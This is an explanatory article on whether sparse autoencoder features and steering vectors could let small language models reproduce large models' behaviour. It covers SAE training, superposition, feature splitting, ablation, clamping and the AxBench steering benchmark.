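# Whether sparse autoencoder features let small models reproduce large models' behaviour

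## What it would mean for a small model to match a large one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to study a language model's internal workings. The language model represents each fragment of text as a long list of numbers that mean little individually. The SAE rebuilds each list from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Researchers call each entry a *feature*, and many features correspond to a recognisable subject, such as a landmark or a security flaw in code.

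Some features recur in models of very different sizes, so it may be possible to make a small model behave like a large one by transferring the right features into it or switching on the ones it already has. This would be useful because large models are more capable, while small ones are much cheaper to run. Whether it could work depends on how language models compute and on what "behave like" means.

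### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts out as an embedding, a list of numbers from a lookup table, and then passes through a stack of *layers*. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe two blocks in each layer. An attention block gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block then processes the result at each position separately. Neither block overwrites its input. Each computes an update and adds it on:

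after attention = input + attention output

after the layer = after attention + feedforward output

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

An *activation* is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. The *residual stream* is the running total that every layer takes its input from and adds its output to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel through which layers exchange information but which does no processing itself. A model's *hidden size* is the length of its activations, which ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

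Hidden size varies even within one family of models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) describes three models with roughly 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (2B, 9B and 27B), the numbers that training adjusts. Their hidden sizes are 2,304, 3,584 and 4,608, and they have 26, 42 and 46 layers. Nobody can copy an activation directly from the 9B model into the 2B model, because the activations are lists of different lengths and the models' layers do not match one to one.

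Even if two models' residual stream vectors had the same length, there would be no reason to expect position 500 in one to mean the same thing as position 500 in the other. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave a model's behaviour unchanged. Moving anything between models therefore requires a translation step, usually an *affine map*, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift.

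### Concepts as directions

If single positions mean little, the meaning must lie in their combinations. The textbook example comes from older models that gave each word one fixed list of numbers. Subtracting "queen" from "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if one direction ran from female to male whatever the word. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the more general claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. One activation can lie far along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with the Matterhorn, using directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramid, peak and perhaps the Matterhorn itself.

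An SAE turns the hypothesis into a sum. It approximates an activation as

activation ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a feature's direction and each f is its strength on that token. Nearly all the strengths are zero on any given token.

It is unsettled how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the way language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, but it gives little reason to expect features to carry over from one model to another, because evidence for one feature in one model does not establish anything about other features or other models.

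Directions do give researchers a handle on behaviour. A *steering vector* is a direction that they add to a model's activations while it generates text:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

To make a vector for answering in French, for example, researchers can take a model's average activations on French text and subtract its average activations on English text. This doesn't require an SAE, but the direction of an SAE feature can steer the model in the same way. The best-known example is a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers strengthened it, the model's output shifted towards the topic of the bridge.

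Ordinary steering vectors and SAE features are easy to confuse, but results for one may not hold for the other. SAE training finds directions that help reconstruct activations, which may not be the directions that cause a behaviour. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) note this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* when explaining why they optimised separate vectors for steering.

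### Base models, post-training and distillation

A *base model* has learned only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model. Google DeepMind first trained the Gemma 2 base models on pairs of prompts and good responses. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a second model fitted to human preferences scored the answers. Reasoning models also learn to write out their working at length before they answer.

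*Distillation* trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Ordinary training gives the student one correct next token at each position. In the form of distillation used for Gemma 2, the student sees the teacher's whole probability distribution over next tokens, and training minimises

− Σ P_teacher(token | context) × log P_student(token | context)

summed over tokens. The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Distillation is already a standard way to make small models more like large ones, so any method based on features has to compete with it.

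Google DeepMind distilled the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models but trained the 27B model directly on text. It used 2 trillion tokens for the 2B model, 8 trillion for the 9B and 13 trillion for the 27B. Comparisons between base models are therefore complicated even within one family, because the models can differ in training method and amount of data as well as size.

### The hopeful argument

With these terms in place, the case for transferring features goes like this:

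1. Models of different sizes learn many of the same features.
2. Features drive behaviour, because strengthening one changes what the model writes.
3. A large model's advantage on a task lies in which features are active, and when.
4. So a small model with the same features active at the same moments should show the large model's behaviour.

The Master Key Hypothesis of Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) is the closest published version of the idea that SAE features let small models reproduce large models' behaviour. The hypothesis is that capabilities correspond to directions in a small subspace of a model's activations, and that a linear map can transfer those directions to another model and produce the capability there. These directions are ordinary steering vectors rather than SAE features.

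The argument depends most on the claim that the large model's advantage lies in its active features. This could be false even if features recur and influence behaviour. Suppose a direction represents "check the last step of this calculation". Adding it to the residual stream supplies that signal, but the later layers still have to do the checking, using weights that steering doesn't change. The Golden Gate Bridge feature worked in a model that had already learned a lot about the bridge.

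The small size of the intervention is another reason for doubt. A steering vector for Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers at each layer where it is applied. The 27B model has about 26 billion parameters outside its token embeddings, compared with 2 billion in the 2B model. If the large model's advantage is spread across those extra parameters, a few thousand numbers will not transfer it to the small model.

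The idea could still work, because a small model might contain mechanisms that it rarely uses. If so, a small intervention that activates them could help a lot.

### Shared features, carried-over behaviour, matched performance

People tend to say that a small model "matches" a large one when they mean one of three different claims. The first is that the two models *share features*, meaning that their dictionaries contain entries that respond to the same things. The second is that a *behaviour carries over*, so that a direction that makes the large model answer in French has the same effect on the small one after being mapped into its activation space. The third and most ambitious is that the small model *matches the large one's performance*, meaning its accuracy on some set of tasks.

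A small model can match a large one in its representations, its response to steering, or its ability, and evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the next. For example, a small model that switches to French on command may still get the answers wrong. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested versions of all three in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. The models' representations were similar, but steering the response language carried over for only some languages, and a hybrid that began in one model and finished in the other was limited by the weaker model.

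A small model can also match a large one's performance without anyone transferring features between them. In Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the smallest model, E2B, with an effective 2.3 billion parameters, roughly matches the previous generation's 27B model. It scores 60.0 against 67.6 on MMLU Pro, a broad knowledge test, and 37.5 against 20.8 on the problems of AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition. Small models routinely catch up with older large ones through changes in design and training, so the open question is whether features offer a shortcut.

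### The size gap, the training gap and the combined gap

"Smaller" and "weaker" are also different things. Scores that Balasubramanian and colleagues report for Ministral-3, a family of open models, show this on a set of mathematics exam questions:

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 46.9 | 68.7 |
| 8B | 50.7 | 70.6 |

The *size gap* (down a column) is 3.8 points for the base models and 1.9 for the post-trained ones. The *training gap* (along a row) is about 20 points at either size. The *combined gap*, from the 3B base model to the 8B post-trained one, is 23.7 points.

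The 3B model's own post-training raises it to 68.7. A method that raised the 3B base model to 68 using directions from the 8B post-trained model would therefore reproduce the effect of post-training and provide almost no evidence about size. It would still close almost nine tenths of the combined gap, so it would be fair to report that a small model had nearly caught up with a large one.

Size matters far more on other tasks. On AIME 2026, the post-trained Gemma 4 E2B scores 37.5 and the post-trained 31B scores 89.2, although both write out their reasoning. A study of the training gap gives no reason to expect steering to close a size gap like this one.

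### Dormant and missing capabilities

A *dormant capability* is one that a model has but shows only when prompted or steered in the right way. A *missing capability* is one that the model would have to acquire through training. Balasubramanian and colleagues make this distinction and conclude that steering, like prompting, can draw out only abilities the model already has.

The prompting baselines illustrate the difference between a dormant capability and a missing one. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the Gemma 2 9B base model got 3.0% right when the prompt asked for the answer alone. The same model got 66.6% when the prompt encouraged step-by-step working, so most of its ability was dormant. The 2B model went from 5.8% to 13.3% under the same change, which suggests that it mostly lacks the capability.

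The capability may be less absent than it looks. Google DeepMind reports 24.3% for the 2B base model on the same test with five examples in the prompt. If a prompt or a steering vector succeeds, the model already had the capability. Failure is harder to interpret, because the capability may be absent or the researcher may have tried the wrong thing. After several well-designed attempts fail, it is reasonable to conclude that the capability is missing, but that conclusion is always provisional.

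The hopeful argument holds only if the small model already has most of the capability it fails to show. This is more plausible for the training gap, since post-training starts from a base model that has already learned a great deal. It is probably not true of the size gap, because the large model's extra parameters may store facts and procedures that the small model never learned, which would leave no hidden capability to activate.

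### Gap recovered

Many studies report their results as *gap recovered*, the share of the difference between a weaker and a stronger model that an intervention closes:

gap recovered = (score after intervention − weaker score) ÷ (stronger score − weaker score)

Suppose a base model scores 40, a stronger model scores 80, and the base model with steering scores 50. Steering has closed 10 points of a 40-point gap, so the gap recovered is 25%. A value of 0% means no improvement, and 100% means the steered model matched the stronger model's score. The value exceeds 100% if the steered model outscores the stronger one, and it is negative if steering lowers the base model's score.

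Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as "performance gap recovered". They used it for a different problem, measuring how much of a large model's ability survives when a small model supplies its training labels. Venhoff and colleagues apply it to the training gap between a base model and a reasoning model of the same size.

Researchers choose both the small model's baseline and the large model's score to compare it with, and either choice can make a result look better than it is. For example, if steering raised Gemma 2 9B to 66% on GSM8K, that would be far above its score with an answer-only prompt but no better than its score with the prompt "work step by step".

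The choice of stronger model matters even more when comparing models of different sizes. In one case from Venhoff and colleagues, steering raised a 0.5B base model's score on a mathematics test from 27.3 to 36.2. The reasoning model of the same size scored 36.6, and steering recovered 95.3% of the gap between them. The 32B reasoning model scored 95.8, and the same improvement recovers about 13% of the gap to that model.

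## How sparse autoencoders find features

Anyone who wants to transfer features between models first has to find them. Individual neurons, the separate numbers that a feedforward block computes on the way to its output, mostly can't serve as features because many are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Strengthening this neuron would push the model towards several unrelated subjects at once. Some later evidence suggests, however, that neurons are more readable than such examples imply.

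### More features than dimensions

The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. An activation of 2,304 numbers allows only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore give each of many thousands of features its own direction. This causes some interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too.

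In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually zero, the network stored extra features at overlapping angles, an effect called superposition.

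Superposition works only if features that interfere with each other are rarely active together. Suppose five features have directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, and only one is active, with strength 1. Projecting the activation onto each direction gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Setting everything below 0.35 to zero leaves the right answer. But if two features that aren't neighbours are both active with strength 1, the projections are 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the inactive feature between them, so the same rule picks out the wrong one. Such collisions are usually rare in text, because most tokens have nothing to do with any given feature's subject, such as the Matterhorn or Korean.

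Neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly but gives the other three equal probability in the remaining contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the model always gives two tokens equal probability, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training reduces loss, so it favours the neuron that fires in two contexts. Partly for this reason, the team gave up on training models with readable neurons and looked for features in existing models.

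### From an activation to a few features

An SAE is trained to reverse the compression. It turns an activation into a longer list of feature strengths, mostly zeros, that could have produced it. If most of the strengths didn't have to be zero, endless combinations of features would fit equally well, and there would be no way to tell which was right.

To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers first run the language model on a large body of text and record its activations at one place in the network. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations. The language model stays fixed while the autoencoder trains.

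The *encoder* turns each activation x into a list of feature strengths f:

z = W_enc x + b_enc

f = ReLU(z)

W_enc is a matrix with one row per feature, and b_enc is a list of constants called biases. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is active only if its entry in z is positive. The list f is usually much longer than x.

The *decoder* then rebuilds the activation from the few strengths that remain:

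x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the feature directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to lower a loss, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write as the average over activations of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an *L1 penalty*, which multiplies each feature's strength by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of its direction, and adds up the results. The coefficient λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the SAE could lower the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

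Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should learn. After training, they work out what a feature responds to, usually by reading the text that activates it most strongly.

Each feature has two sets of weights, a row in the encoder and a column in the decoder. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) treats the decoder column as the feature's direction. Researchers also add this column when they steer a model. The encoder row only has to detect the feature, and its weights may partly reflect the need to ignore interfering features.

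### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a dictionary has three directions, each of length 1:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8)

The activation (1.2, 1.6) equals both 1.2 d₁ + 1.6 d₂ and 2 d₃. Both reconstructions have zero error, so they differ only in their penalty, which is 2.8λ for the first and 2λ for the second. Mixtures of the two fall in between. For example, using d₃ at strength 1 leaves a remainder of 0.6 d₁ + 0.8 d₂, which gives a total penalty of 2.4λ. Among these exact reconstructions, the loss is therefore lowest when only d₃ is active.

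d₃ is the right answer if the model has a single concept in that direction. But the model might instead have two separate concepts, d₁ and d₂, that happen to occur together here in those proportions. The numbers would be identical and the loss would still favour d₃, because sparsity is an assumption about how models organise information, and it can be wrong.

### Three ways to enforce sparsity

The encoder still has to find the sparse description. If its rows equal the three directions and its biases are zero, z is (1.2, 1.6, 2.0). All three features are active, and the reconstruction is (2.4, 3.2), twice as large as it should be. The encoder needs a way to set the first two features to zero, and the main SAE designs differ in how they do this.

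The early SAEs relied on the L1 penalty, ReLU and the biases. A bias of −1.6 on every feature would silence d₁ and d₂, but it would also cut d₃ from 2.0 to 0.4. Training can correct much of this reduction with larger encoder weights, but not all of it, because the L1 penalty itself pushes strengths below their true values. With d₃ alone at strength s, the loss is (2 − s)² + λs, which is lowest at s = 2 − λ/2. If λ is 0.4, that is 1.8 instead of the true 2. Templeton and colleagues call this *shrinkage* and believe it significantly harms SAEs.

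A *TopK* SAE keeps the K largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. With K = 1, it keeps the 2.0 unchanged and reconstructs the activation exactly. It needs no L1 penalty, so it avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes. However, K is the same for every token, no matter how simple or complicated the text is.

A *JumpReLU* SAE learns a separate threshold θ for each feature:

f = z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise

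A threshold of 1.8 would block the 1.2 and the 1.6 and let the 2.0 through unchanged. The loss penalises the number of active features, known as L0, instead of their total strength:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The number of active features changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training, and researchers substitute an approximate one. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, prefer JumpReLU because it gives a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. They also replace the count with a penalty for deviating from a target number of active features, such as 10 or 100 per token.

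### The 2023 and 2024 studies

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, about the simplest language model that poses the problem. They trained SAEs on the neurons' activations rather than on the residual stream, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. One of its features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in this way. The researchers searched the 20 strongest examples for every neuron and found Arabic in only one example.

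Templeton and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders would work on a model that people used, Claude 3 Sonnet. They took residual stream activations from its middle layer and trained three dictionaries, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. Many features responded to the same idea in several languages, and some also responded to pictures of it, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. Most of the features randomly sampled from the smallest dictionary did not closely match any single neuron, as 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the preceding layers.

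One feature was active on code that adds numbers, including functions that call another function to do the adding. The researchers set it to five times its maximum strength and asked Claude for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. This is good evidence that the feature affects computation and isn't just a label for a topic. But Claude could already add, so the result is little evidence about a small model that can't.

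### What changes with dictionary size

Researchers choose how many features a dictionary has, and different sizes give different features for the same model. In the one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 had three, and one of 16,384 had many more. A San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary for Claude became two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M one. Bricken and colleagues call this *feature splitting*. They conjecture that there is an ideal set of fine-grained features, which smaller dictionaries summarise.

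Larger dictionaries also add concepts that smaller ones lack. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features for the same layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. For each feature in the larger dictionary, they found the most similar direction in the smaller one, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for those at right angles. They classed 657 features as novel because their best match scored 0.7 or less. One of these responds to "make sure", and its closest match, at 0.35, responds to words like "suggest" and "note".

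Bussmann and Leask then added features one at a time from the larger dictionary to the smaller one. Of the 657 novel features, 628 reduced the reconstruction error. Of the other 879, 598 increased it, because the smaller dictionary already covered what they represent. They admit that the 0.7 cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but the two groups clearly behave differently.

*Feature absorption* is harder to notice than splitting. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for mountains and another for the Matterhorn. The Matterhorn is a mountain, so both features ought to be active whenever the text mentions it. But as in the two-dimensional example, the loss is lower if the two directions are combined. The Matterhorn feature's direction then includes the mountain direction, and one feature is active instead of two. As a result, the mountain feature is inactive on the Matterhorn but still active on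 other peaks.

Absorption leaves gaps in the general feature that reading only the text on which it is active won't reveal. It also makes models harder to compare. Two models could represent mountains in the same way and still have dictionaries with different gaps, so their mountain features would look less alike than they should.

In its announcement *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind reports that Matryoshka training fixes certain flaws in its earlier SAEs. This technique requires the first part of a dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest, so general features there cannot leave gaps for more specific features to fill. McDougall and colleagues still list the technique's effect on feature splitting as an open problem.

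Some features in a dictionary are *dead*, which Templeton and colleagues defined as never being active over 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in the 1M dictionary, 35% in the 4M dictionary and 65% in the 34M dictionary, which left the largest with about 12 million working features. Dead features are partly a training failure, and Bricken and colleagues revived some by periodically resetting their encoder weights to match activations that the SAE reconstructed badly.

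### What the dictionary misses

Even the largest of these dictionaries is far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the 34M dictionary. Whether a concept gets its own feature depends on how often it appears in the data. A concept has a 50% chance of having one when its frequency is roughly one divided by the number of working features, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features to have that chance. The team thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of all the features in Claude. Finding the rest with the methods of the time would have taken much more computing power than training Claude.

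A missing feature is therefore weak evidence of a missing capability. Claude clearly had information about the boroughs that had no feature, perhaps represented by a combination of broader features. A small model could likewise represent what a large model's feature represents, even if the small model's dictionary has no counterpart to that feature.

The reconstruction is incomplete as well. Every activation is the sum of what the SAE rebuilds and an error e:

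x = x̂ + e

One way to measure the reconstruction error is to divide its average square by the average squared error from always guessing the average activation. In the Claude study, the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance, so this ratio was at most 35%. Adding features reduces the error, with diminishing returns. In Bussmann and Leask's experiments, going from 768 to 98,304 features cut the squared error from 2.72 to 1.14, but the last doubling lowered it by only 0.07.

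Researchers can also replace x with x̂ in the running language model and measure how much worse its predictions become. In the one-layer model, the dictionary of 4,096 features preserved 79% of the feedforward block's contribution to prediction, and the dictionary of 131,072 preserved 94.5%. On this scale, 0% means predictions as bad as those with the block's output deleted, which is a low baseline. Bricken and colleagues warn that each further gain is likely to need more and more features. The rare ones among these matter a great deal when comparing models of different sizes, because rare facts and skills are probably a large part of what large models have and small ones lack.

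Steering with an SAE feature can avoid the error altogether. Jørgensen and Hansen, following Templeton and colleagues, set one feature's strength to a chosen value α, decode, and then add e back. Everything else cancels out:

new activation = x + (α − fⱼ) dⱼ

This is an ordinary steering vector whose strength varies from token to token, and it leaves whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct unchanged. A method that used only features to rebuild a large model's activations inside a small one would lose the large model's reconstruction error, e.

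An SAE describes an activation at one point in the network, not the weights that act on it next. *Transcoders*, a related design, predict a feedforward block's output from its input, which comes closer to describing the computation.

### Open collections for several model sizes

Training SAEs for every layer of a model is expensive. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2. Researchers with smaller budgets can use collections that companies have released, three of which each cover several sizes of one model family. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) built the original Gemma Scope, mostly on base models. McDougall and colleagues built its successor, Gemma Scope 2. The third is Alibaba's Qwen-Scope, which covers seven models, according to *Qwen AI Releases Qwen-Scope* (2026).

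| Collection | Model family | Sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | 2B and 9B, plus selected layers of 27B |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 | 1.7B and 8B |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3.5 | 2B, 9B and 27B |

Qwen-Scope's other two models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token.

Gemma Scope 2 is the most convenient set of SAEs for comparing model sizes. It has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features for every layer of every model, and dictionaries of up to about a million features for four layers of each model. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026), for example, used it to find language-specific features in both the 1B and the 4B model. But equal dictionary sizes don't guarantee a fair comparison. If the 27B model represents more features than the 270M model, a dictionary of 16,000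 captures a smaller share of the 27B model's features, and some differences between the two dictionaries will come from the SAEs rather than the models.

The collection also covers the base and chat versions of each model. For the chat versions, McDougall and colleagues took the base model's SAE and trained it further on chat data, which makes the two dictionaries directly comparable. This method doesn't work for models of different sizes, because their activation vectors differ in length. Researchers instead have to match features after training or train a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models.

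## How features are tested

Anyone who wants to use a feature to change a small model's behaviour has to find out both what activates it and what effect it has, because the two may not match. A feature that is active whenever a model apologises might cause the apology, or it might only respond to the user's complaint.

Showing that a feature drives a behaviour takes several kinds of evidence, and each of the usual tests supplies only part of it. The feature should be active when the behaviour occurs and mostly inactive otherwise. Removing it should weaken the behaviour, and strengthening it should produce the behaviour where it would not have appeared. A similar change to an unrelated feature should not have the same effect.

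### Reading the text that activates a feature

The easiest test is to run the model on a large body of text and read the passages that activate the feature most strongly. If the top twenty are all about mountains, a reasonable first guess is that the feature represents mountains.

A feature's strongest activations may not show what it usually responds to, because most of its activations are weaker. Even the Arabic-script feature in the one-layer model was less accurate when its activations were weak. Other features are much vaguer. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might turn out to respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

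The strongest examples also can't show where a feature fails to respond. If a feature were active only on the Matterhorn, every top passage would still be about a mountain. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore measure both *precision*, the share of a feature's activations on which the concept is present, and *recall*, the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature is active. The top passages give a rough idea of precision but not of recall. Judged as a mountain feature, the Matterhorn feature would have high precision and low recall, while a feature for all landscapes would have low precision and high recall.

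The choice of text also matters. Jørgensen and Hansen cite earlier work in which a neuron's apparent meaning changed depending on which dataset the examples came from.

### Labels written by a language model

Nobody can read examples for millions of features, so researchers have a language model do it. The model sees passages that activate a feature and writes a short description. It then gets the description and a set of new passages, and predicts which of them activate the feature. The version that Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, use scores the label as

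label score = correct predictions ÷ passages tested

A high score means that the description predicts when the feature is active on text like the test passages. How informative the score is depends on those passages. Suppose the Matterhorn feature is labelled "mountains" and tested on ten passages about the Matterhorn and ten on unrelated subjects. The label's predictions are correct for all twenty. Adding ten passages about other mountains lowers the score to 20 out of 30, because the label wrongly predicts that the feature will be active on them.

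Two labelling models can also describe the same feature differently. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can inspect features, lists one from Qwen3-32B with the label "the impact, the most, the risks". A second labelling model described it as a detector of common function words, especially "the" and forms of "to be". Both labels fit text containing "the", but only the first suggests that strengthening the feature would make a model write about risks.

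A good label score does not show that the language model learned the concept. As a baseline, researchers have trained SAEs on language models with random weights. The usual summary scores often can't establish whether an SAE has found anything that the language model learned to compute. One possible reason is that text already has a lot of sparse structure, which a random network passes on. For example, even an untrained model gives each token its own embedding, so an SAE could find features that detect single words, such as "mountain". Those features could get good labels although the model has learned nothing about what the words mean.

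### Ablation

To *ablate* a feature is to set its strength to zero and leave the rest of the activation alone:

new activation = x − fⱼdⱼ

If a model stops doing something when researchers remove a feature's direction from its activations, it was relying on that direction. This is better evidence than a label, because the researchers have changed the feature and observed the effect. But a strong feature makes up a large part of the activation, and removing any large part may damage the model's output in general. As a control, researchers can remove an unrelated feature of similar strength and check whether the model loses the same behaviour.

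An ablation that has little or no effect is even harder to interpret. Other features may have the same effect as the ablated one, which is likely when a large dictionary has split one concept into several features. Some of the concept may also lie in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Shrinkage also makes the SAE underestimate how strongly a feature is active, so ablation removes only part of it.

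Ablation tests whether a model needs a feature to produce a behaviour. For the feature to transfer to a small model, it must be enough to produce that behaviour there, which ablation does not test.

### Clamping

*Clamping* is steering that sets a feature's strength to a chosen value, usually a high one. If the behaviour then appears, the feature's direction can cause it. Anthropic let the public try this with the Golden Gate Bridge feature for 24 hours. Lee (2024) recalls in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* that Claude worked the bridge into its answer whatever the question.

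If clamping a feature changes a model's output, that is convincing evidence that the feature influences the output, but it doesn't show what the feature does in normal operation. Researchers often clamp features far above their natural range. In the Claude study of code that adds numbers, for example, the feature was clamped to five times its maximum. The later layers then receive activations unlike any that occurred in training, and may respond in ways they never otherwise would.

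Clamping can also raise a feature on some tokens and lower it on others. Setting a feature to 5 adds 5 where it was inactive but subtracts 3 where it was at 8. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) avoids this by adding the same amount of the feature's direction at every token.

Steering also needs a control, such as a random direction of the same length or a randomly chosen feature. Comparing methods at the same nominal strength can be unfair, because that strength may change the output much more under one method than another. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, instead compare methods at strengths that shift the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount. They also separate the effect of steering from the effect of replacing an activation with its reconstruction,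 since the replacement changes the output even without steering.

### AxBench and the reply to it

In 2025, Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways of steering. The model receives an ordinary instruction, and the steering method has to work a given concept into the answer. GPT-4o then rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean:

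score = 3 ÷ (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

A zero on any of the three ratings makes the score zero. Jørgensen and Hansen steered a model with an alcohol feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning to drink responsibly. The answer received ratings of 1, 2 and 2, which gave a score of 1.5. When they used a China feature and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model gave a guide to Beijing. That answer got full marks for the concept but scored zero overall.

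Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and that prompting works much better than either SAE steering or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. If prompting works better than steering with SAE features, there is little reason to transfer those features between models.

Jørgensen and Hansen replied in May 2026 that AxBench had underestimated SAEs. They kept its scoring but chose and labelled the features differently. Their labels were the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their questions on eleven Stack Exchange forums, rather than descriptions written by a language model. For each tag with at least 50 posts, they looked for features whose activity predicted it. They then dropped features that showed little sign of affecting the model's output and kept the 50 best feature-tag matches.

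Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the strength of each feature separately, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all of them. They tried 20 values between 100 and 575 for each feature, and scored the chosen value on instructions they had not used to choose it.

On the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA but worse than prompting. A hidden difference in set-up probably doesn't explain the improvement over AxBench's results, because 100 random features with their original Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as AxBench had reported. Better labels don't fully explain it either, because the features Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than random ones even with the old labels.

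The two results are compatible because AxBench measured how well a typical labelled feature steers, while the reply measured how well carefully selected ones do. AxBench's measurement may be more relevant to moving a behaviour from a large model to a small one. Jørgensen and Hansen could choose which concepts to test based on the features in the dictionary, keeping "baseball" only if some feature matched it. But someone who wants to transfer a particular behaviour needs a good feature for that behaviour, and the dictionary may not have one.

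The reply has other limits. The same method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a different collection of SAEs, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model. The judge, GPT-4o, also makes mistakes, some of which lower the SAEs' scores. When a "training" feature made the model draw a house out of the word "hypertrophy", GPT-4o gave it zero for the concept, even though hypertrophy means muscle growth.

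AxBench tests whether a concept appears in the answer. The alcohol feature scored well by adding an irrelevant warning to a correct translation. A score on this benchmark, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence of whether steering can make a small model better at mathematics.

### Whether readable features steer better

Researchers usually choose a feature to steer with because its label seems to fit. Wang and colleagues tested whether labels are a good guide by training 90 SAEs, one for every combination of three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B), five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE had about 16,000 features. They used 100 features from each SAE to give it a label score and an AxBench steering score, then checked whether the two scores ranked the SAEs in the same order.

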